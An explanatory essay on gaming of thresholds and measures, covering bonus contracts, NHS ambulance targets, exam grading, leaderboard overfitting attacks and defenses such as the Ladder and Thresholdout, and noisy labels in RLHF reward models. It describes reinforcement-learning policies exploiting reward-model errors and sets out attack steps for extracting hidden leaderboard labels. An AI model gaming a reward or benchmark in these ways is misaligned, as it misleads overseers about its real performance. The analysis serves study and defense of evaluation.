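Someone just short of a threshold can work harder, falsify the record, or take a risk. Suppose an employee gets a bonus of 100 for producing at least 50 units and can safely produce 40. Playing safe earns no bonus. A gamble with a four-in-five chance of 50 units and a one-in-five chance of none has the same average output but pays an average bonus of 80.

An employee who could safely produce *y* units, for any *y* below 50, can use the same trick to trade them for a *y*/50 chance of the bonus, which is worth 2*y* on average. To an employee who doesn't mind risk, the step is therefore equivalent to a rate of 2 per unit up to 50 units and nothing more after that. The employer could have offered that contract openly, which would give the same incentive at the same average cost without anyone needing to gamble.

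*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) proves a general version. The agent can freely add random variation to output, as long as the average stays the same. The employer's best contract then makes the agent's utility *concave* in output, meaning that each further unit is worth no more to the agent than the last. If the agent is indifferent to risk and the employer cannot levy fines, pay under the best contract rises in a straight line with output.

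A pay curve encourages employees to gamble wherever it bends upward, even if it has no jump. If pay is zero up to 50 units and 2 per unit beyond that, an employee who can safely produce 50 units earns nothing by doing so, but would earn 20 on average from a coin toss between 30 and 70 units. An employer may want such a bend because very high output is often the best evidence of effort. Pay that rises in a straight line with output is the closest the employer can get to it without making gambles attractive.

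In slides on the paper, Georgiadis, Barron and Swinkels call risk-taking a particularly insidious form of gaming because it is hard to prevent by monitoring and can be enormously costly. They quote Ben Bernanke, who as head of the US Federal Reserve in 2009 blamed pay practices at some banks for excessive risk-taking that contributed to their losses.

Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their agent, a fund manager, also controls both effort and risk, but they find that under general conditions the best contract is a fixed bonus for beating a threshold. The results probably differ because the models allow different gambles. Barron and colleagues let the agent freely add any fair gamble, so the agent can exploit any sudden jump in pay. A manager with a narrower choice of portfolios may have no gamble that exploits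 the threshold.

Steps also have an older theoretical defense. Ederer and colleagues recall that James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a contract with just two wages can come close to the ideal. Holmstrom and Milgrom objected that the employer would need to know the worker's preferences, beliefs and technology very precisely to place the step, and that small mistakes could make the contract perform badly. The classroom example has a simple version of this problem, because the pupils' levels are spread out and one pass mark cannot be close to all of them.

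A reinforcement learner that maximizes average reward is risk-neutral. If the reward is 1 for any response of quality 0.7 or above and 0 otherwise, a policy that always produces responses of quality 0.65 gets no reward. A policy that produces 0.9 half the time and 0.4 the other half has the same average quality but gets an average reward of 0.5. Rounding a reward model's scores creates smaller steps of the same kind.

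### Hiding the target

If people game a target because they know exactly what it is, one remedy is to tell them less about it. Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, proposed this for the National Health Service. They likened demanding full disclosure of the rating formulas to demanding that every speed camera display when it is on and what speed triggers it. A Soviet nail factory with a target in tonnes is supposed to have made only enormous nails. Its manager might have behaved differently without knowing whether inspectors would weigh the nails or count them.

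Bevan and Hood did not want to make everything random. Announcing the date of an inspection gives the organization a reason to examine itself carefully beforehand. They also warned that if managers cannot predict at all what will count, they become fatalistic and treat the system as a lottery.

The gambling argument suggests that this danger is greatest among the weakest performers, at least when the final result is a pass or a fail. Like Bentham, Bevan and Hood took the unseen exam as their model. A pupil who would score 40 by revising everything thinly could instead learn half the syllabus well, scoring 60 if the questions fall on that half and 20 if they don't. The average is still 40, but the chance of reaching a pass mark of 50 rises from zero to one in two. A pupil who would score 60 by revising everything is certain to pass, and a similar bet between 80 and 40 would cut that chance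 to one in two. Unseen questions therefore encourage strong pupils to cover the whole syllabus and weak ones to bet on part of it. Random weights on a hospital's targets could have the same effect on a hospital that expects zero stars.

Hiding the cut-off is more promising. Suppose the government drew the ambulance cut-off for each call at random from between six and ten minutes. Rewriting 8:01 as 7:59 would then raise the chance of credit by less than one percentage point, whereas under the fixed target it turned a miss into a hit. But a published sliding scale, with full credit at six minutes falling steadily to none at ten, gives the same incentive on average without secrecy. Under either scheme, understating the response time by a full minute still gains a quarter of the credit, so someone has to check the records.

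The health service tried something like Bevan and Hood's idea, though not as an experiment. In the first two years of star ratings, managers knew the government's priorities and main targets but not exactly how it would assess them, and they learned the details only about a week before the ratings were published. In response to complaints, the inspectorate published the third year's list of targets while that year was still under way. Because every organization switched at the same time, the change cannot show whether the uncertainty had reduced gaming. The eight-minute target had in any case been public since 1996.

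The ambulance ratings stayed unclear for longer on less urgent calls, which had a slower response standard. Results on this standard fed into a scorecard that depended on how other services performed until the final year, so nobody could tell in advance how much a given result would count. Services made little progress on the standard. This seems to count against the idea that uncertainty improves performance, but the scorecard also carried less weight than the main targets, which may fully explain the lack of progress.

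By 2006 Bevan and Hood had refined the proposal. They argued that targets should be transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time, and that random visits and proper audits of the data should back them up. The English system was then moving the other way, toward self-assessment and using readily available data instead of site visits. Outside health care, *U.S. News* said in 2010 that it would stop being totally transparent about how it calculates its rankings, as Ederer and colleagues note.

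### When letter grades draw more effort

The case against visible steps has so far been about people who care about the credit itself. Students may care more about how they compare with their classmates. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, show that letter grades often make such students work harder than exact marks do.

Suppose a strong student scores 80 without working and either 80 or 90, with equal probability, with work. A weak student scores 60 without working and 70 with work. Each gains one point of status for finishing ahead, loses one for finishing behind, and gets zero for a tie. With exact marks, the strong student finishes ahead whether or not either of them works, so neither has a reason to work.

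The teacher could instead announce only grades, with an A for 85 and above, a B for 65 to 84 and a C below that. If the weak student works and gets a B, the strong student will tie by not working and has an even chance of an A by working, so working gains the strong student half a point of status on average. If the strong student works, the weak student is certain to finish behind with a C but has an even chance of a tie with a B, so working also gains the weak student half a point on average. Both students will work if the burden of effort is less than half a point.

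The A has to be hard to get. If the strong student earned one every time by working, the weak student would finish behind whether or not they worked, and would stop trying. This is the intuition behind another of Dubey and Geanakoplos's results, that when abilities differ widely, the best scheme gives fewer A's than there are top-quality students. An earlier version of *Grading Exams* adds that if everyone knows everyone's ability, fixed grade boundaries work better than a curve. In the example, if a curve gave the A to whoever came first, the strong student would always get it, and neither student would work.

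The argument for coarse grades makes two demanding assumptions, that students care mainly about rank and that grades replace exact marks as the basis for comparison. If students could still see the marks, the stronger student would again be ahead without working. The argument is also strongest when abilities are far apart, because exact marks already make a little extra work worthwhile for two evenly matched students.

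Experimental evidence supports the assumption about status, though not the grades. Bevan and Hamblin describe a study of 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. Researchers publicized some hospitals' performance, reported other hospitals' results only to their managers, and gave the rest no report. The first group made significantly greater efforts to improve. Its managers did not expect to lose patients, and they were right, but poor performers worried about their reputations.

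The star ratings are closer to a test of the grades themselves. English ambulance services' exact percentages had been public since 1998–99, but only three services met the target in 2000–01. The large improvement came after the government turned the figures into stars. But the stars also put chief executives' jobs at risk. Six of the twelve chief executives whose hospitals got zero stars in 2001 lost their jobs, so fear of dismissal may explain as much of the response as pride in rank.

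In Dubey and Geanakoplos's model, students can raise their scores only by working or by luck. The result is therefore a reason to expect more effort from coarse grades, but not a reason to expect less gaming. In the ambulance services, effort and gaming rose together. Bevan and Hamblin doubt that a government can get more effort without risking gaming, because managers are unlikely to take a measure seriously if nobody has a reason to game it. Bevan and Hamblin would keep the ratings and build in checks against gaming from the start.

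## Leaderboards that round or blur the test score

A machine-learning leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy on test examples whose answers the host hides. Competitors submit predictions, see a score, change something and submit again. One contest on Kaggle, the most widely used competition site, drew 35,247 submissions.

The garbling argument, that a designer with exact scores gains nothing by blurring them, is about scores used to reward an agent after it has acted. But a leaderboard competitor sees a score after every attempt and can use it to plan the next one. The scores reflect both real progress and accidents of the test set, because any finite test set contains more of some kinds of example than the world does. Fitting a model to those accidents is called *adaptive overfitting*. It raises the proxy reward (accuracy on this test set) without improving the true objective (accuracy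 on new examples), and competitors can do it without meaning to. The host can keep the exact scores and show competitors blurred ones.

### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and a competitor submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. Nearly all of them score between 48% and 52%. The competitor keeps the 500 or so that score above 50% and takes their majority vote on each label.

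The lists that survive were slightly lucky and are right on about 50.6% of the hidden labels. A majority vote of 500 such lists is right on about 61%. On new examples it is still right half the time, because the scores carried no information about those. With *k* submissions and *n* labels, the false gain is roughly

$$0.22\sqrt{k/n},$$

as long as *k* is well below *n*. Blum and Hardt prove the square-root rule, and the constant comes from a normal approximation. The same approximation gives these reported accuracies for a competitor whose true accuracy is 50%:

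| Random submissions | Test set of 4,000 labels | Test set of 40,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.6% | 51.1% |
| 400 | 57.1% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| 4,000 | 71.4% | 57.1% |

The vote does most of the damage. Simply picking the best of 1,000 random lists would give a score of about 52.6%.

Rounding the scores is an obvious but poor defense. Kaggle's usual five decimal places make no difference, because the attack still works with errors of up to 1/√*n*, or 1.6 percentage points here. Rounding to the nearest whole percent even helps the competitor slightly. The competitor then keeps only the lists reported at 51% or more. Fewer lists qualify, but by chance they score higher on average, and the vote reaches about 62%.

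Rounding to the nearest five points would make almost all the random lists look alike. But the boundaries between rounded scores stay fixed, and a competitor can find one. They could start with an honest model reported at 75% and turn it into a list of guesses reported at 50%, a few predictions at a time. Somewhere along the way the reported score changes, and a dozen or so well-chosen submissions will find the exact prediction that changes it. From there, changing any other single prediction can show whether that prediction was right.

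Attacks of this general kind work on real leaderboards. Whitehill, in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), used one on a cervical cancer screening contest scored by log-loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily. If a competitor gives each example in a small batch a different confidence, different combinations of true labels produce different scores, so the score reveals the labels. Whitehill got a perfect 0.00000 and ranked fourth of 848 without downloading the training data. The attack can succeed even if the site returns scores with limited precision. (This was the contest's first stage, which was mostly for information. Kaggle decides its winners on separate data that competitors get no feedback from.)

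### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to say nothing about a submission unless it is clearly better than the last one reported. The host picks a margin η and then, for each submission:

1. computes its error rate on the hidden labels;
2. if this beats the last reported error rate by more than η, rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it;
3. otherwise repeats the last reported figure.

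Unlike a rounding boundary, the bar moves every time somebody clears it, so a competitor can't keep testing labels against the same one.

Write $R_t$ for the figure reported after *t* submissions and $R_D(f_i)$ for the true error rate of submission *i*. However the competitor chooses the submissions,

$$\Pr\Big\{\big|\min_{i\le t} R_D(f_i) - R_t\big| > \varepsilon + \eta\Big\} \le \exp\!\big(-2\varepsilon^2 n + (1/\eta + 2)\log(4t/\eta) + 1\big).$$

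With a well-chosen margin, the error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. The number of submissions, $k$, appears only inside the logarithm, whereas under ordinary scoring the error can grow with the square root of $k$.

The proof is a counting argument. A competitor's next submission can depend only on the answers so far. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the reported figure can fall by η only about 1/η times, and recording the time and new value of each drop takes few bits. With a margin of 5 percentage points and 1,000 submissions, the whole history takes about 360 bits, while 1,000 exact scores on 4,000 labels could take up to 12,000. A short history limits the number of possible submissions, so if *n* is large enough, none of them is likely to have a badly misleading score. This holds for any strategy the competitor uses.

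The guarantee is loose for test sets of ordinary size. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the reported figure is within about 22 percentage points of the true value. Raising the number of submissions to a million widens this margin to just 26 points, while a million labels and 1,000 submissions give a margin of about 3.5 points. Hardt (2017) showed in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that a randomized version improves the rate at which the error shrinks with the number of labels $n$, from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$.

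For practical use, Blum and Hardt replace the fixed margin with a rough significance test. A submission has to beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between their scores, and the host then reports its score with very little rounding. The margin matters more than the rounding because it controls how often the host releases a new score.

They tested this version against the majority-vote attack with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 private ones. Ordinary scoring became strongly biased. Under the Ladder, the attacker did best by keeping only the lists that set a new record, and the bias was no larger than the luckiest of *k* random lists would show anyway. Even with no margin, 1,000 random lists set only seven or eight records, which leaves the attacker very few votes to combine.

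Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, with only small swaps in the top ten. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary contest, but it can't show much benefit because hardly any overfitting had occurred in this one.

A competitor with several accounts has a separate submission history for each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that something like the Ladder is inevitable, but that it needs test data in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the board instead of one for each team, which removes the need to trust that each team has only one account.

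### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, add random noise as well. Their analyst has full access to a training set and wants to check results repeatedly against a hidden one, called the holdout. The host sets a threshold (0.04, say) and a budget *B*. For each model the analyst asks about, the procedure, Thresholdout,

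1. computes the model's accuracy on both sets;
2. adds random noise to the threshold, and returns the training accuracy if the two accuracies differ by less than that;
3. otherwise returns the holdout accuracy plus fresh noise, and takes one unit from the budget;
4. stops answering once the budget is gone.

An analyst who hasn't overfitted the training set therefore learns only that the two figures roughly agree. The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, meaning that swapping one holdout example barely changes the probability of any answer, so testing one label at a time no longer works.

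For *m* questions, accuracy within τ and a failure probability β, the procedure needs a holdout of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2} \cdot \min\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B \ln(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau)}\Big\}.$$

The first factor is the holdout size that *m* questions fixed in advance would need anyway, so letting the analyst adapt multiplies the required size by roughly √*B*. The guarantee lasts until the analyst has asked *B* questions on which the training accuracy is off by more than τ/2. Questions that don't overfit count for almost nothing toward this limit, and their number can be exponential in the size of the holdout.

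A learner can normally average away independent noise, but here the budget prevents that. Asking the same question 100 times would cut the noise by a factor of ten, but would use 100 units of the budget if every answer were noisy.

The analyst in the paper's experiment follows common practice and isn't trying to attack the holdout. Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst looked for attributes correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that the holdout confirmed, and built a classifier that took a vote among the strongest. With 500 attributes, the classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. Because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes, accuracy on it was no longer a valid estimate of accuracy on new data. When the analyst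 used the holdout only through Thresholdout, the estimate was valid, with an error of at most about 0.04, the threshold.

They then made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, so that a classifier using all 20 could reach about 61% accuracy. The analyst still found a good classifier, so the blurring had not hidden the real pattern. Both experiments used a smaller threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so the procedure, like the Ladder, seems to work better than its proof guarantees.

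### How much overfitting occurs in practice

The guessing attack is a worst case, and competitors don't usually submit random guesses. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found little sign of adaptive overfitting. One contest had 35,247 submissions and a public test set of 249,344 examples. With that many submissions, the guessing attack could gain about 8 points on yes-or-no labels, but the top tenth of entries in that contest scored about as well in private as in public. In the other contests, the gap among top entries was typically under 1 point.

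Among the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had larger gaps. Four of these had effectively very small test sets. One had only 90 public examples, for instance, and another had 4,000 recordings from only seven people. In the fifth, the public and private examples came from different distributions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, and question whether limiting reuse of test sets makes results more reliable.

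I would not read this as a verdict on blurring.

Kaggle already limits how often competitors can submit, and because private data decide the winner, overfitting the public leaderboard only improves a competitor's temporary rank.

Standard benchmarks have no private round, but their rankings have also stayed reliable. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy on image benchmarks fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet when researchers built new test sets. The models kept nearly the same order, so the new images were apparently just somewhat different. Fregonara and colleagues then trained 36,000 models and deliberately broke the rule against tuning on the test set, using it to choose settings such as the learning rate from 30 candidates at a time. On CIFAR-10, this picked the same model as proper validation in nearly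 half the runs. It did inflate scores, but in 20 of 24 comparisons the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and rankings barely changed.

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder. Models trained on the same benchmark also tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions test far fewer than a thousand different ideas. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the worst-case gain shrinks as the number of classes grows, and the guessing attack above has only two classes.

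### What honest competitors lose

If a competitor's new model disagrees with the old one on 10% of 4,000 test examples, the practical version of the Ladder requires an improvement of about half a percentage point before it reports a new score. A change that truly improves the model by 0.3 points has about a one in three chance of being reported as an improvement, and a change that does not improve it at all has about a one in six chance.

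The loss is smaller than it looks because the Ladder always compares a new score with the last one it reported. Three real gains of 0.3 points will probably add up to a gain it reports, though the competitor has to use other data to find out which of the three changes helped. Exact scores would not have helped much with this, since a difference of 0.3 points on 4,000 examples is mostly noise. In the photo contest, only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the leader after correction for multiple comparisons.

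### Language-model leaderboards

Language model leaderboards usually report a separate score for each task, which weakens the Ladder's protection. New records soon become rare in a single ranking, but with ten tasks there are many more to set, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be the best at some mixture of translation and arithmetic. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that if the number of tasks is fixed, the test set size needed for reliable scores grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions *k*. If users can weight the tasks however they like, a number of tasks proportional to log *k* is enough to raise the required size to √*k*.

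They also ran the majority-vote attack on archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, which randomly assigned each question to one of two existing models. The attacker then combined the promising routers by majority vote. The final router never came first on fresh questions. It came first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard reported only new records on the overall score, and in 95.2% when it reported task-by-task scores for every router that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

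Requiring a minimum margin of improvement reduced false winners, as the Ladder would suggest. On the HELM Capabilities benchmark, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the rate of false winners from 56% to 8.4% with overall scores, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task-by-task scores. Larger margins reduced false winners further but also withheld genuine improvements. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

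Blurring scores does not protect against answers that leak by another route. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small models built to cheat on benchmarks with public test questions. One scored 99.9% on a set of legal tasks where the best model on the official leaderboard scored 75.7%, a gain large enough to exceed any margin a leaderboard might require. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that leakage is now the most important pitfall in evaluation, and that a test counts as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet.

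The same limit applies to systematic errors in the score. The Ladder and Thresholdout keep a reported score close to what the same scoring rule would give on fresh examples. If the rule is wrong, as it was for the kernels that returned stored answers, the Ladder will still report a 1,000-fold speedup as a new record.

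## Reward models trained on noisy or softened labels

A leaderboard host has exact scores and chooses to release blurred ones. A designer who trains a reward model on human comparisons never has exact scores, because people often disagree about which of two responses is better. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, note that researchers at the AI developer Anthropic agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time, and that OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

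Training a reward model can turn annotators' independent mistakes into systematic errors in the reward. The model's scores are fitted to the comparisons, including the mistaken ones. After training, a given response gets the same score every time, so a policy can learn to exploit any error in that score.

Suppose people don't care about proverbs, and the data contain 20 comparisons in which only one response ends with a proverb. The proverb still has a 6% chance of winning at least 14 of the 20. With 14 wins, the best-fitting scores give the proverb a bonus of ln(14/6), or 0.85. If the designer trains a policy on these scores with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy favors the proverb by about 4,800 to 1. With 2,000 comparisons, luck would typically produce a bonus of only about 0.04 and a preference of 1.6 to 1.

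Researchers have found that random label errors can improve a network, and that less accurate reward models sometimes train better policies. Three claims are easily confused here, and each needs its own evidence: that noise regularizes the reward model (keeps it from fitting chance patterns in the data), that accuracy is the wrong way to judge a reward model, and that noisy labels improve the policy.

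### Random errors that simplify a network

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the parameters slightly after each small batch of examples. A large network can usually fit its training examples perfectly in many ways, and SGD stops at the first perfect fit it reaches because no error remains to correct. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied what happens when the training code adds a new random error to the label at every step. The parameters then keep moving and drift toward simpler solutions.

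A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows why. Its prediction is their product and the correct label is 1, so *a* = *b* = 1 fits perfectly, and so does *a* = 10 with *b* = 0.1. The second fit is more fragile because raising *b* by 0.01 changes the prediction by 0.1 instead of 0.01. If the prediction misses a noisy label by *r*, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the difference *a*² − *b*² by exactly 1 − η²*r*². At a perfect fit without noise, *r* is zero and the parameters stop changing. Noise keeps *r* from staying at zero, so each step shrinks the difference slightly, whether the prediction is too high or too low, until the parameters settle near *a* = *b* = 1.

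Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove a general version. With a small learning rate, SGD with label noise ends up near a stationary point of

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 L(\theta),$$

where *L* is the training loss, θ the parameters, σ² the variance of the label noise and *B* the number of examples in a batch. The trace adds up how sharply the loss curves in every direction, so the extra term penalizes sharp solutions and favors flat ones. For a squared-error loss, the trace at a perfect fit equals

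$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i,\theta)\big\|^2,$$

which measures how sensitive the predictions *f* are to the parameters. This is the penalty Blanc and colleagues had found. In the example it is *a*² + *b*², or 2 for the balanced fit and about 100 for the lopsided one. *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) derives the same dependence for neural networks in general.

The two fits in the example make the same predictions, but in larger models a flatter fit often predicts better on new data. Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a table of 10,000 numbers with a simple underlying pattern from 2,500 measurements. Ordinary SGD fitted the measurements but got the table wrong, whereas SGD with label noise eventually recovered it. Damian and colleagues started with two image classifiers that were perfect on their training data but 76% and 48% accurate on test data. They continued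 training while flipping labels with 20% probability, redrawing the flips each time. The better classifier rose to the accuracy that ordinary SGD reaches from a random start, and the worse one came within a percentage point of it.

These results depend on redrawing the noise at every step, so that the errors on each example cancel over time. A mislabeled comparison in a preference dataset, by contrast, is wrong in the same direction every time it is used in training, and a large network can memorize it. Blanc and colleagues point out that their noise is equivalent to keeping two copies of every example with opposite errors. Keeping every annotator's vote on a disputed pair would come closer to this than keeping only one.

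### Softened labels

Label smoothing limits overconfidence without any randomness. Let *d* be the reward model's score for the response the annotator chose minus its score for the rejected one, and σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) the probability this implies for the annotator's choice. The designer picks a small α and minimizes

$$\ell(d) = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d) - \alpha\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

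With α = 0, the loss keeps falling as the gap *d* between the two scores grows, so training keeps pushing them apart. With a positive α, the loss is lowest at *d* = ln((1 − α)/α). For α = 0.1, this gap is 2.20, which corresponds to the model giving the annotator's choice a 90% probability.

Flipping each label with probability α each time it is used gives the same average loss as smoothing the labels by formula, and Damian and colleagues treat the two as one method. But the random variation from flipping causes the drift toward flatter solutions. Smoothing by formula leaves out this variation, so it only limits the gaps between the rewards.

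That limit matters most when a rare feature wins by chance. Suppose a worthless feature appears in three comparisons and wins all three, which would happen one time in eight. With ordinary labels, its bonus grows without limit, while smoothing with α = 0.1 stops it at 2.20. A feature that people prefer 90% of the time across thousands of comparisons gets a bonus of 2.20 with ordinary labels but only 1.52 with smoothing. Smoothing therefore limits the worthless feature's bonus but still leaves it larger than the preferred feature's.

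Wang and colleagues softened labels more selectively. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders, then averaged the ten gaps between the preferred and rejected responses' scores for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning the rejected response scored higher on average even though the models had trained on the opposite label. These labels were often wrong, at least by GPT-4's judgment. In a separate validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest.

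They then trained policies with no KL penalty. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's divergence from its starting point rose sharply late in training and fluctuated. When they softened or reversed the suspect labels, the divergence grew steadily. Some of these reward models also pushed clear-cut pairs further apart, but that change alone left the policy as unstable as before, so the treatment of the labels probably stabilized it. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts and less clearly so on ordinary requests.

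This is reasonable evidence that softened labels regularize a reward model, but it doesn't support adding noise, because the method works by finding noise and reducing its influence.

### What mislabeled comparisons do to a policy

Suppose someone flips 25% of the labels at random before training. An improvement that people prefer 90% of the time now wins only 70% of its comparisons, so its bonus falls from 2.20 to 0.85. The proverb wins half its comparisons on average with or without the flips, so it is just as likely as before to get a bonus of 0.85 by luck, and that bonus now equals the real improvement's. Raising β or rescaling the scores can't distinguish the two. More data can, but the designer needs roughly four times as many comparisons because the flips halve every real departure from an even split.

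Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran experiments with exactly this rate of flips. A large reward model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts in place of human judges. They trained much smaller reward models on those labels, with or without the flips. They then used the smaller reward models to improve a language model through reinforcement learning and through best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They tried *n* as high as 12,500.

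Their remedy was to train five reward models on the same data from different random starting points and combine the scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-*n* sampling, this improved the final result over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores still led to gaming, whereas the cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent gaming, which considerably reduced performance, while the cautious ensembles needed a penalty of only 0.01.

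A bigger percentage gain over a weaker starting point is only indirect evidence that noise made gaming worse. The paper's appendix gives more direct evidence. Coste and colleagues used noisy labels when they tried to reproduce earlier findings on gaming because they found the effect hard to observe without them.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared three sources of labels: human annotators, a pool of 13 simulated annotators with added random flips, and a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator. With human or noisy simulated labels, harder optimization improved the policy up to a point and then made it worse. This decline didn't occur with the consistent labels. Human judges preferred the answers of the policy trained on noisy simulated labels to those of a fixed reference model 43% of the time, about the same as the 44% before reinforcement learning. The policy trained on consistent labels won 50% of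 the time.

The GPT-4 annotator differed from the pool in more than its consistency, so the random flips may not explain the whole gap. In further tests in the paper, gaming was strongest when flips and multiple annotators were both present, but some seemed to occur with flips alone. Consistency is also not the only thing that matters, since the policy trained on real human labels won 55% of the time even though those labels were much less consistent than GPT-4's.

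### The accuracy paradox

The best-known result in favor of imperfect reward models comes from *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness.

To vary accuracy, Chen and colleagues used reward models from different points in training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for the relevance models, which had between 2 and 2,852 training steps, from 64% to 77% for the factuality models, and from 44% to 70% for the completeness models. On all three tasks, and for all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model, not the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate models had overfitted.

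This experiment involved no added noise, so we can't infer from it that noise helps. A reward model that stops training early differs from the same model trained longer in its accuracy and in the size and spread of its scores, and any of these differences could affect the policy.

The measurement is also weak. Three other reward models scored the finished policies, but their accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71% were hardly better than those of the best models being tested. Also, if ten reward models were equally good for training policies, the most accurate would have a one in ten chance of coming first in each combination of task and model size. It would have a 39% chance of not coming first in any of the nine combinations, even if they were independent. The result is fair evidence that a few extra points of accuracy didn't matter much here, but it does little to show that they did harm.

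Chen and colleagues also stopped training whenever a policy moved too far from its starting point. This was a sensible precaution against gaming, but it excluded the stage of training when an inaccurate reward model does the most damage.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a better explanation for results like these. Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model puts responses in the right order. The speed of learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, among the responses the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure this by the *reward variance*,

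$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

which is the variance of the scores *r* when the policy π responds to the prompt *x*. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3.

Suppose a policy usually writes one of four responses, equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, in the correct order, and gives low scores only to gibberish that the policy never writes. This model is perfectly accurate, and its scores have a variance of 0.000125. Another model scores the four responses 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, which swaps the top two. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and its scores have a variance of 0.075, 600 times as large. Other things equal, the lower bound on training time is about eight times as high for the perfectly accurate model.

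To test this, Razin and colleagues again used a strong reward model in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but barely separated the scores. The five had reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. The perfectly accurate model had a variance of 0.11 and raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of the two was highest, at 0.94. Six reward models are too few for precise correlations, and including one built to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly helped lower the correlation for accuracy.

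For the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward. But with longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell because agents gamed those models. A less accurate reward model can therefore improve results in a short training run but worsen them in a longer one.

Reward variance only partly explains the accuracy paradox. On relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, but on factuality its rewards were less variable.

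The theory doesn't support using noisy labels either. Random flips shrink the gaps between good and bad responses, as the 90% preference example showed, and any variance they add is due to chance. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that variance helps when it separates responses of different quality and does harm when it separates equally good ones.

### Errors that speed up learning

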